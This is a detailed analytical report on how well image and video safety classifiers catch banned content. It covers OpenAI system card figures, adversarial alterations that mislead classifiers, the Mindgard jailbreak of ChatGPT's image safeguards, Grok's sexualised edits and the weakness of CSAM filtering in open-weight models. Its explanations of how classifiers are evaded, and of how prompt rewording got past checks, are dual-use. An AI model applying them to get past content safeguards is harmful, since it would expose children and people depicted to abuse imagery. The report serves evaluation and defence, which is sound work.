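A service can use published error rates to set its threshold, plan human review and decide where to add another safeguard. Tech Policy Press reports that organisations sometimes abandon a tool because they cannot evaluate it. They often cannot find out whether a supplier trained on confirmed abuse images or uses a proxy. Publishing error rates can also push developers to improve their tools. Rodriguez and colleagues say that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

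The main security objection is that offenders could use the figures to avoid detection. Tech Policy Press replies that determined offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that a service should have several safeguards so that one failure does not defeat them all. An average recall figure does little to help an offender predict whether a particular picture will get through. Detailed examples of missed images could be more useful, but a developer could share those only with vetted organisations.

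Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish test results. A developer that publishes a recall of 61.3% for one group invites criticism and perhaps legal trouble, while a competitor with a worse classifier can avoid both by publishing nothing. Without a shared test, even honest figures from two developers may not be comparable. Tech Policy Press accepts this difficulty but argues that developers can still describe the tests they have run and their limits.

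OpenAI is now the first developer to publish such a model card, and both ROOST and Rodriguez and colleagues have praised it for doing so. These endorsements are not independent, because Camille François, the founding president of ROOST, co-wrote both Tech Policy Press articles on the subject with Margaret Mitchell and J. Nathan Matias. Their practical case is still persuasive, since without the card nobody outside OpenAI would know about the lower recall for Black children. ROOST's review software, Coop, also puts some pressure on other developers by showing a model card for every outside tool, even if the fields are empty.

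Tech Policy Press proposes that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure collection of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. The developers would receive results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, without seeing the images. This would make figures from different companies comparable and let smaller developers test their tools lawfully. The organisation would have to keep adding new material and stop developers from submitting so many versions that they fitted their classifiers to the test.

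Independent testing has been done, but on a small scale. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* presents what it calls the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for online child protection. It covered five prototypes that the British government had funded for use in encrypted services, and some failed to meet some of the criteria. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has started research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and Rebecca Portnoff, who was Thorn's vice president of data science in 2024, leads that work.

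A shared test could measure each classifier's recall and false positive rate. A service would still need to estimate the base rate in its own traffic to predict how many of its flags would be wrong. An image generation service would also need the test to include images like those its own model makes.

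## Classifiers on generated and deliberately altered images

An image classifier works best on images that resemble the ones it was trained on. Distribution shift is the difference between those training images and the ones it later checks. It affects a classifier trained on photographs when it checks generated images, because these often differ from photographs in style, layout and texture.

The small red-bicycle detector shows how this causes a miss. It gave the bicycle on the canal railing 0.9 for circles and 0.8 for red, which made a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. If the generator painted the same scene as a watercolour, the softer wheel outlines might lower the value for circles to 0.5. The total would then fall to −0.6 and the score to 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5. A person would still see a red bicycle, but the detector would miss it because it learned what wheels look like from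 photographs.

### Real-world and generated pictures compared

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on about 10,000 images. Roughly half were real-world images from the web, and the rest came from Lexica, a public gallery of images generated mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, including violence, hate and self-harm, taken from OpenAI's policy for an earlier image generator. The collection contains no CSAM.

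They tested five conventional classifiers, most of which cover only a few of the categories. They also tested three vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that can answer written questions about a picture. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The bicycle detector with 90% recall and 65% precision has an F1 score of 0.75.

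| Classifier | Trained on | Categories | F1, real-world | F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own check | No training of its own | Sexual | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world images | Sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real-world images | Sexual | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | Sexual | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | General data | All 11 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
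| InstructBLIP | General data | All 11 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA | General data | All 11 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The two classifiers trained on real-world images did worse on generated ones, while the one trained on generated images did much better on them, as expected under distribution shift. But two of the vision-language models also did better on generated images, so these images are not harder for every classifier. How well the training images match the images being checked matters more than whether they are generated.

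Small differences in F1 between the real-world and generated images are weak evidence that a detector works better on one than the other, because F1 also depends on the share of images that are unsafe. That share was about 36% for the real-world images and 44% for the generated ones. A detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate on both would score 0.74 on the real-world images and 0.78 on the generated ones. GPT-4V's equal scores could therefore mean that it was slightly worse at classifying the generated images.

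The effect varied widely by category for Q16, the fifth conventional classifier. On generated images, its score fell from 0.64 to 0.34 for hate and from 0.76 to 0.38 for deception, but rose from 0.63 to 0.84 for shocking images. Many of the errors on generated images involved styles and layouts that are rarer in photographs. Qu and colleagues tested whether these features cause errors, using 17 real-world images and 153 variants of them. Accuracy generally fell as the features became stronger.

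Across both sources, the classifiers' F1 scores averaged nearly 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but less than 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. For hate, Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. GPT-4V had the lower F1 score, but a service that mainly wants to avoid missing unsafe images might still prefer it.

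The annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, so some of the errors may be on pictures that reasonable people would label differently. GPT-4V's score also depended on the wording of the question. It was 0.61 when the question asked only whether a picture was safe, and up to 0.71 when the question included definitions of the categories.

### What training on generated images improved

Qu and colleagues then built their own detector, PerspectiveVision, by training LLaVA on 80% of their collection. It scored 0.84 on the remaining 20%, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4V. The same three people labelled the training and test images, so some of that lead probably comes from learning how they label pictures.

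Five outside collections give a fairer comparison of PerspectiveVision and GPT-4V. Their published averages are nearly equal, at 0.836 and 0.830, and a plain average of the five scores gives 0.81 and 0.79. PerspectiveVision had a larger lead, 0.68 to 0.58, on the one outside collection made up of generated images. Training on generated images therefore seems to help with generated images from elsewhere, but a score of 0.68 still leaves many errors.

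The operator of an image generator has an advantage because it can train its classifier on pictures from its own model, though it would have to retrain the classifier when the model changes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a 2026 study of newer image generators, cites research in which detectors trained on older versions of Stable Diffusion did worse on newer versions until they were trained further. Those detectors appear to have been designed to tell generated images from real ones, but a safety classifier could become outdated in the same way.

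Later guardrails, models built specifically to enforce safety rules, have not all improved on the general-purpose GPT-4V. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores on nine of the UnsafeBench categories: 0.23 for Llama Guard, 0.44 for QwenGuard, 0.47 for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 0.72 for the paper's own model. GPT-4V's score of 0.71 covers 11 categories, so the comparison is rough, but the first three guardrails scored well below it.

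### Recall on other collections of generated images

A service cannot work out from an F1 score how many banned pictures its filter would miss. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, reports recall and false positive rates separately, measured on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten image generators. People checked all the pictures.

| Image filter | Recall | False positive rate |
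|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| MultiHeaded, with further training | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

The two commercial moderation services missed most of the harmful pictures, probably in part because they do not cover every category tested. The prompts used to generate the pictures included copyright infringement and disinformation, for example. The services may also set their thresholds to limit false alarms. If one picture in 1,000 were harmful, about 15% of Azure's flags would be correct, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o would catch four times as many harmful pictures.

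*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 6,432 prompts in 14 categories and labelled the risky pictures that image generators made from them. It reports accuracy on risky pictures only, or recall. Q16 averaged 48% and an NSFW detector averaged 17%. The detector caught 98% of the most explicit pictures, but its average was low because it caught almost nothing in the categories it was not built for.

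Six multimodal language models averaged between 59% and 76% when given only a definition of each category. All six caught at least 77% of the pictures related to drug crimes, but none caught more than about 5% of those showing illegal trade. When Zhang and colleagues gave them the risky elements to look for in each picture, recall for illegal trade rose to between 57% and 88%. The models could evidently recognize much of what was in the pictures but often failed to connect it with the category.

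With these hints, the best model averaged 92%. The same result can't be expected from an output check, because nobody has listed the risky elements of a newly generated picture. The test also has no harmless pictures, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports the third, much smaller test, which compares three filters with labels that two people agreed on for 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's own check agreed with the people on 59.0% of the images, a detector from an earlier study called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a moderation API on 89.2%. These rates don't separate unsafe images that a filter missed from safe images that it wrongly flagged. If 80% of the images were safe, a filter that never flagged anything would agree with the people 80% of the time.

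The three tests used different pictures and definitions, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate. In all three, though, the results depended heavily on the choice of filter. On the same generated pictures, one filter can catch most of the harmful ones while another misses nearly all of them.

### Why tiny changes can mislead a classifier

Unlike distribution shift, which nobody intends, adversarial examples are made deliberately. Someone changes an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

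A simplified bicycle detector shows why this is possible. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by 0.02 or −0.02, and the total for the canal picture is 1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0002. But if every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls from 1 to −1, and the score drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they also combine thousands of small signals.

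Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures changed by random noise and by three standard methods of computing deliberate changes. For each classifier, they took 500 pictures that it had judged correctly, repeated this three times, and limited how far any pixel could change. Robust accuracy is the share of changed pictures that the classifier still judged correctly.

The published averages overstate the classifiers' robustness because they include random noise, which hardly affected any classifier. The table also gives the average for deliberate changes alone and the result for the most effective method against each classifier.

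| Classifiers and pictures | Published average | Deliberate changes only | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conventional, real-world | 30–51% | 7–34% | 0–0.2% |
| Five conventional, generated | 29–44% | 5–26% | 0–0.3% |
| InstructBLIP, real-world | 56% | 42% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP, generated | 63% | 51% | 32% |
| LLaVA, real-world | 73% | 65% | 46% |
| LLaVA, generated | 67% | 57% | 47% |

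An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the last column matters most for security. All five conventional classifiers failed almost completely. The two vision-language models did better, but each still misjudged more than half of the altered images.

Qu and colleagues conclude that most classifiers are easier to mislead with generated images than with real-world ones. They suggest that classifiers are less confident about generated images, so a smaller alteration is enough to change the classification. The averages support their conclusion, but the kind of image makes little difference under the most effective method of alteration, which reduced the conventional classifiers' accuracy to almost zero on both.

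PerspectiveVision did far better. Even against the most effective method, its robust accuracy was 93% on pictures from UnsafeBench and 88% on an outside collection of generated images. This is a surprisingly large gain, since its training did not include deliberately altered pictures. However, the methods were limited to 100 rounds of adjustments, and an attack with more rounds might lower its accuracy further.

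### From open classifiers to commercial ones

The researchers ran these tests on classifiers they could download and inspect. The methods require the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For the simplified detector, knowing the gradient means knowing the 10,000 weights. Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of the robustness test because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

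Attackers usually have much less access to a commercial classifier than to an open one, for the same reasons that apply to a perceptual hash on a company's servers. The near-zero results for open classifiers are therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed on one the attacker can't inspect.

These results still suggest a risk for private classifiers, because a change computed for one classifier sometimes misleads another, particularly if the two share components. Four of the five conventional classifiers use CLIP, an openly available model that turns pictures into lists of numbers. If a company builds its private classifier on such a model, attackers can practise on something similar. UnsafeBench did not measure how often changes carry over from one classifier to another, so the size of the risk is unclear.

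Uploads are more exposed to deliberate alteration than finished pictures are, as with attacks on perceptual hashes. When checking finished pictures, distribution shift is probably the more common problem. OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier reports results for generated images separately, which helps with this, but none of these studies tested how a commercial CSAM classifier handles deliberately altered images.

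### Tests of models that apply a written policy

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models change their verdict on an image when the written policy changes. It has 2,000 questions about 265 images. Each question supplies seven policies, and the model should block the image if it breaks any of them.

Nearly every image appears under some policies that allow it and others that ban it. For example, one policy might ban a photograph of a red bicycle on a road sign, while another allows it because it makes an exception for signs. A model gets credit for such a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

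| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Pairs correct | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 0.40 | 19% | 1.1 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.58 | 46% | 1.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 0.71 | 51% | 6.0 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 0.77 | 72% | 0.2 seconds |
| People | 89% | 0.90 | Not reported | Not reported |

Random guessing would get about 25% of the pairs right, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than chance on this measure. A model can score below chance by often giving the same verdict under both policies, which always gets one of the two wrong. These cases are deliberately difficult and near the edge of a policy, so all three general models would presumably do better on ordinary pictures.

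Song and colleagues' small specialised model did best on the kinds of policy used in its training, with an F1 score of 0.87. On new kinds, its score fell to 0.67, below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.74. This drop is another example of distribution shift, caused by a change in the policies rather than the images.

Letting a model reason before it answered had mixed results. Reasoning raised the share of correct pairs from 19% to 30% for Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, but it also raised the time per picture from 0.1 to 13 seconds. Song and colleagues' own models did better when trained to give only a short verdict.

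The study did not test deliberately altered images or the safety reasoning model that OpenAI runs on its image generator. The known recall figures for that model come from OpenAI's own tests. There are no known outside tests of the model and no known public measurements of how it handles adversarial examples.

### Video

A video can break a rule even if none of its frames does, because the meaning may depend on the order of events or on the sound. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why image filters are not enough. Checking more frames also makes a wrong flag more likely. If a service checked ten frames and each had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of harmless videos. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would probably be lower.

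*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on text, images, sound and video. In one part of the test, the models' average recall was 89% for images alone and 42% for video alone. The video figure overstates their performance because it includes two models that caught at least 98% of the harmful videos but also flagged about half of a set of blank ones. The 11 other models that could process video averaged 31% on video and 93% on images.

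This gap comes from a single collection of videos. On two others, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.84 and a recall of 86%, though the second collection paired each video with a written question. *OmniGuard* (2025) also reports leading results for its models on video, yet the larger of them caught only 26% of the videos in the collection where the others did badly. Good results on one collection evidently don't reliably predict good results on another. Wang and colleagues also tested material that users send to a model, which may differ considerably from a video generator's output.

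The system in *SafeLens* screens every video quickly and uses slower reasoning only for uncertain cases. Nahin and colleagues report that it outperformed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both real and generated videos. They drew their training data from SafeWatch, a collection of two million videos, most of which no person had reviewed. They found wrong labels in it and kept only 48,000 videos for training. None of these studies tested the output check of a hosted video generator.

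## How much the final check catches when earlier filters fail

If a service checks both the request and the generated image, it shows a banned image only when both checks miss it. How often that happens depends on how often each check misses and on whether they tend to miss the same cases.

### Two checks with the same blind spots

Consider only the requests that would produce a banned picture if nothing stopped them. For these requests:

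chance that the service shows the picture = chance that the request passes the first checks × chance that the picture passes the last check, given that the request passed

The formula uses the output check's miss rate for banned pictures whose requests got past the prompt filter. That condition, at the end of the formula, is easy to overlook, and a developer may know only the miss rate for banned pictures in general.

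Suppose 1,000 requests to the bicycle service would each produce a red bicycle. The prompt filter stops 900 of them. The output check, if run on all 1,000 pictures, would miss 100. Both checks have a recall of 90%, but users see only the red bicycles that both miss, so the number they see depends on how much the two sets of 100 misses overlap.

| Overlap between the two checks' misses | Caught by the output check, out of 100 | Shown to users | Share of the 1,000 |
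|---|---|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| Half of the misses | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| All of the misses | 0 | 100 | 10% |

With complete overlap, the output check adds nothing, although a test on all 1,000 pictures would still give it a recall of 90%.

How much the two checks' failures overlap depends on why the prompt filter failed. If the image generator adds a bicycle that the prompt didn't request, such as one on a canal railing, the output check can detect it as well as any other bicycle. But if neither check treats a tandem as a bicycle, a request for a red tandem will pass the prompt filter and the resulting image will pass the output check.

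This second kind of failure is a reasonable worry because OpenAI uses one safety reasoning model to check both inputs and outputs. If the model also receives the request when it checks the picture, which OpenAI does not specify, misleading wording could affect both checks. However, the same model can make different errors on text and on pictures, and a separate language model also checks the request first. Measurement is needed to determine how much the failures overlap.

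### The ChatGPT Images 2.5 results

For the ChatGPT Images 2.5 system card, dated 8 September 2026, OpenAI tested its whole set of safeguards with prompts it wrote to elicit banned pictures. An automated evaluation sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests or pictures, and banned pictures that a user would have seen. OpenAI tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and retested Images 2.0 for comparison.

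The last column below is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and shown shares. For Sunburst, that is 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Banned picture shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93% |

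OpenAI designed these prompts to produce unsafe pictures, but more than three-quarters of them produced safe ones. The 1.09% figure is therefore low partly because of how the generator responds to such requests. A service with the same checks but a more compliant generator would show more banned pictures.

Sunburst's results differ a good deal between categories.

| Category | Blocked | Banned picture shown | Share stopped |
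|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Other | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Sexual content is also where the generator itself helped least. Only 10.4% of those prompts produced a safe picture, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. For wrongdoing, the generator produced a safe picture 86.9% of the time, but the checks let through about a fifth of the rest. OpenAI does not explain why the checks did worse on wrongdoing. One plausible reason is that a picture in this category may be banned for what it helps someone do, which is harder to see than nudity or blood.

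Some of these percentages represent very few pictures. The three models showed banned sexual content in 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% of cases, which match one, two and four pictures among 193 prompts. Sunburst's 0.52% is therefore probably a single picture. The exact 95% confidence interval for one in 193 is about 0.01% to 2.9%.

The share stopped is more certain, because the check blocked 172 pictures and let one through, which gives an interval from about 97% to nearly 100%. For extremism, the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, where the check blocked six pictures and let no banned ones through. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, so the 100% in the table is much weaker evidence than the 99% below it.

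The percentages for wrongdoing fit 245 prompts, with 25 pictures blocked and seven banned pictures shown. The interval for the share stopped is about 60% to 91%, which is below the whole interval for sexual content, so the difference between the two categories is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for prompts like the ones OpenAI wrote.

The improvement over Images 2.0 is less certain. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in banned pictures shown was statistically significant. The overall percentages are consistent with a set of 3,112 prompts, in which case Sunburst would have shown 34 banned pictures and Images 2.0 would have shown 51.

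### Why 95% is not the output check's recall

OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked if any of its safeguards stopped it. Some of those blocks happened before the model generated an image, and the card does not list them separately from blocks on finished images, so the recall of the output check alone could be much lower than 95%.

For every 1,000 prompts, the safeguards blocked about 219 and let through about 11 banned pictures. The table shows three ways to divide the 219 blocks, assuming each blocked request would have produced a banned picture.

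| Blocked before generation | Blocked by the output check | Shown | Output check's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219 | 11 | 95% |
| 150 | 69 | 11 | 86% |
| 200 | 19 | 11 | 63% |

The assumption is also generous because the 95% includes requests that an earlier check blocked but that the generator might have turned into safe pictures. The generator did this with most of the prompts it received.

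### What the Images 2.0 card adds

The older system card, from April 2026, is more useful here because OpenAI reported the two layers separately. It generated pictures from 3,112 difficult prompts, and an automated grader judged 685 of the pictures to be banned. OpenAI then worked out which of these each layer would have caught on its own. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

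| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The prompt check missed 156 of the 685 banned pictures, or 22.8%. The image check missed 27 of those 156, or 17.3%, so a user would have seen 3.9% of the banned pictures.

The image check therefore caught 83% of the banned pictures that the prompt check missed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 88%. This is probably the closest published figure to the recall that matters for an output check. The image check did somewhat better on banned pictures that the prompt check also caught, catching 89% of them. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have escaped both, but 27 did. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

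OpenAI ran the same test on thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can use tools before it draws. The grader judged 464 pictures to be banned. The prompt check missed 242 of them, and the image check caught 184 of those, or 76%. The image check also caught 78% of the pictures that the prompt check had caught, so the two checks missed the same pictures hardly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI had to run the same prompts more than once to collect enough banned pictures, so these results are less certain than results from 464 separate cases would be.

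On this evidence, the two layers fail together only slightly more often than independent checks would, which is better than one might expect when both use the same model.

However, the 685 leave out any banned pictures that the grader and both checks all missed. Suppose there were 50 such pictures in instant mode, the ordinary mode without the extra reasoning. The prompt check would then have missed 206 banned pictures, and the image check would have caught 129 of those, or 63% instead of 83%. OpenAI could estimate how many such pictures there are by having people examine a random sample of the pictures the grader labelled safe.

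### A better generator can make the check look worse

The two modes of Images 2.0 reached almost the same result in different ways.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that the grader judged banned | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Banned pictures that escaped both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Escaped pictures as a share of all pictures generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

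The checks missed a share of banned pictures more than three times as large in thinking mode as without it. But the generator produced far fewer banned pictures in thinking mode, which OpenAI attributes to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. As a result, the final rate of banned pictures was about the same in both modes.

The banned pictures that remain in thinking mode may be harder to recognise. A model that understands a request well enough to avoid obvious violations will leave mostly borderline or unexpected ones, and both checks would then catch a smaller share of them, even with no change to the checks. If so, a developer who judges an output check only by its recall could wrongly conclude that the check had got worse when the generator had improved. Measuring the share of all requests that lead to a banned picture being shown avoids this problem.

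Comparing results across system cards is also risky. Images 2.0 showed banned pictures in 0.9% of cases in its own card and 1.64% in the Images 2.5 card, although the number of prompts appears to be the same. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards between tests. Comparing the 0.9% with Sunburst's 1.09% would make the newer model look worse, but it did slightly better than Images 2.0 when both were in the same test.

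OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which came out in November 2026. A fair comparison of Images 2.5 and 2.6 would require testing both with the same prompts, grader and safeguards, so the final percentages in their separate cards are not enough.

### From a fixed test to a live service

OpenAI cautions that its results apply to a fixed set of prompts. A real user can react to a refusal by asking for something else.

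*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) measures a generator's security by the number of attempts a person needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. At Sunburst's overall rate of 1.09%, that chance passes one half at 64 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a user who repeats one idea may fail every time, while a user who learns from refusals may need fewer attempts. The calculation still shows why a generator with a low success rate per prompt needs a second safeguard, such as suspending accounts that are repeatedly blocked.

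The number of banned pictures also depends on how often people make such requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. The 1.09% rate applies to people trying to defeat the safeguards, so multiplying it by all 4 billion images would overstate the number of banned pictures, at about 44 million a week. To use an invented figure, if one image in 100,000 came from a request as difficult as those in the test, there would be 40,000 such requests a week and about 440 banned pictures shown. OpenAI could replace the invented figure by publishing an estimate of how common these requests are.

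Outside tests cover some other companies' generators but don't measure each safety layer separately. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. Both did badly on violent and disturbing pictures. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because the prompts and the definition of a safe result differ.

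The description of how the two systems fail is more informative. Nano Banana Pro tends to change a risky request to produce a milder picture. Seedream relies more on blocking, and when a request gets past its filters, the picture tends to be highly toxic or disturbing. In the terms of OpenAI's test, Seedream's generator itself provides less protection, so each miss by its filters does more harm. Neither result gives the recall of an output check, and none of this evidence covers the image generator of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

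### ChatGPT pictures that passed every check

*Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) cites a June 2026 BBC report that Mindgard, a British security company, had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit pictures. According to CybersecAsia, the prompts did not explicitly ask for such content.

Output checks are meant for this situation. If the safeguards were running as OpenAI describes them, the output check ran on these pictures and passed them.

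The press accounts do not give the number of attempts Mindgard made or the number of pictures the service blocked, so the miss rate is unknown. The case does not contradict the system cards, because a safeguard that stops 95% of the banned pictures in a test still misses some, and a security company looks for the kinds of request it misses most often. The average miss rate on a fixed test can be low even when one of these kinds gets through nearly every time, particularly if the test contains few examples of it.

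CybersecAsia reports that the researchers found the weakness on 1 January and told OpenAI on 28 January. OpenAI said it had added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers found that small variations of the prompt still worked afterwards.

Rewording a request should have much less effect on a check that examines only the picture. If different wordings led to similar pictures, an output check trained to recognise those pictures would have stopped them all. OpenAI may have mainly repaired the checks on the request. Alternatively, the new pictures may have differed enough from the old ones to pass the output check, or the harmless wording may have influenced the safety reasoning model's assessment of them. OpenAI has not said which safeguard it changed.

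The researchers found the weakness before OpenAI released Images 2.0 or Images 2.5, so the case may be weak evidence about the current output check. OpenAI could settle this by adding Mindgard's prompts, and variations on them, to the test set for its next system card and reporting the result for each layer.

### Grok's edited photographs

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X that users can ask to generate and edit pictures. Around New Year 2026, many people used it to make sexualised images of real people from their photographs.

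Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. These figures don't give a miss rate, because some of the pictures may have been within X's rules, and researchers who collect public posts cannot count the pictures that a service blocked.

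Mindgard's staff were looking for a weakness, whereas many Grok users apparently just asked for such pictures in public. An output check with quite ordinary recall could have stopped a large share of the pictures if xAI had set it to block them. So the failure may have been one of policy rather than detection, since even a perfect detector will let through any kind of edit that the company's rules allow.

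Rules on edited photographs are also hard to apply from the picture alone, because a harmless holiday photograph at the beach can look identical to an edit that its subject never agreed to. To tell them apart, the check would have to compare the result with the uploaded photograph and the request. OpenAI analyzes uploads and prompts together, which is meant to identify malicious edits of this kind, but the published results do not include a separate measure of how well this works.

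Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The reports that prompted the investigation included sexualised images of children that might be CSAM under British law. The Act requires services like X to take proportionate measures to protect users from illegal content, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to assess and reduce the risk of spreading it.

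X then announced measures to stop users from editing photographs into explicit images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation.

Ofcom says that before reaching a final decision on X, it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it believes the company broke the law, and consider the company's response. In a later update, Ofcom was still requesting information and described the provisional decision as a possible future step, so it had not yet established whether X broke the law or which safeguard failed. A final decision could be valuable evidence on output checks, because Ofcom, unlike outside researchers, can compel a company to answer questions.

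In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit generated images still on the platform. Grok may still have been producing them, or users may have made them before the new restrictions or with another tool. An output check runs once, when the generator finishes a picture, so a company that improves its check still has to search for the pictures that the old one passed. Hash matching would help find copies once reviewers had confirmed the originals, and the company could run the new classifier over its stored pictures to find the rest.

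### Models that anyone can run

Every safeguard described so far depends on a company that controls the generator. The developer of an open-weight model can include an output check, as Stable Diffusion 1.5's did, but has no dependable way to make people use it. For a user who runs no checks, both chances in the formula at the start of this section are 100%, which leaves only the chance that the model can draw the banned picture.

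Developers can try to reduce that chance by removing certain pictures from the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested this using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. They removed pictures of children from two public collections, trained models from scratch on the rest, and asked people to judge whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

The removal was incomplete from the start. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in pictures and captions, and the best found 94%. In a training collection of billions of pictures, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures of children.

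Someone who could only write prompts, as on a hosted service, needed at most 12 to get the picture with high probability. The filtering had some effect, since the children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But someone with access to the model's parameters could undo the protection with further training, even if the filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". The filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects related to children, such as playgrounds.

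In the first case, if an output check caught 83% of the banned pictures, a person would need about six times as many attempts on average, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. Each blocked attempt would also give the company a reason to examine the account. On a private computer, a failed attempt uses only a little computing time, and nobody else learns of it.

Creţu and colleagues therefore propose different standards for closed and open-weight models. A closed model is secure if a person would need a very large number of attempts to make it produce the banned picture. An open-weight model is secure only if changing it to produce that picture takes about as much effort as training a new model. Existing methods of changing a model take far less effort.

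Images generated on a private computer may still be scanned later, when someone uploads them to a service that checks for CSAM. Scanning at that point can limit how far the images spread, but they have already been created.

The IWF found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the monthly average more than doubled. These totals don't show whether open-weight models or failing checks at hosted services are to blame, because they are not broken down by which generator made each image or whether an output check examined it. They also depend on where the IWF's analysts looked and how much time they had, and one person with one model can produce a large number of images.

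Creţu and colleagues cite reports that an older family of open-weight models is popular among people who make this material. This indirect evidence makes it plausible that many of the images never passed through a hosted service, but it isn't enough to estimate the share.

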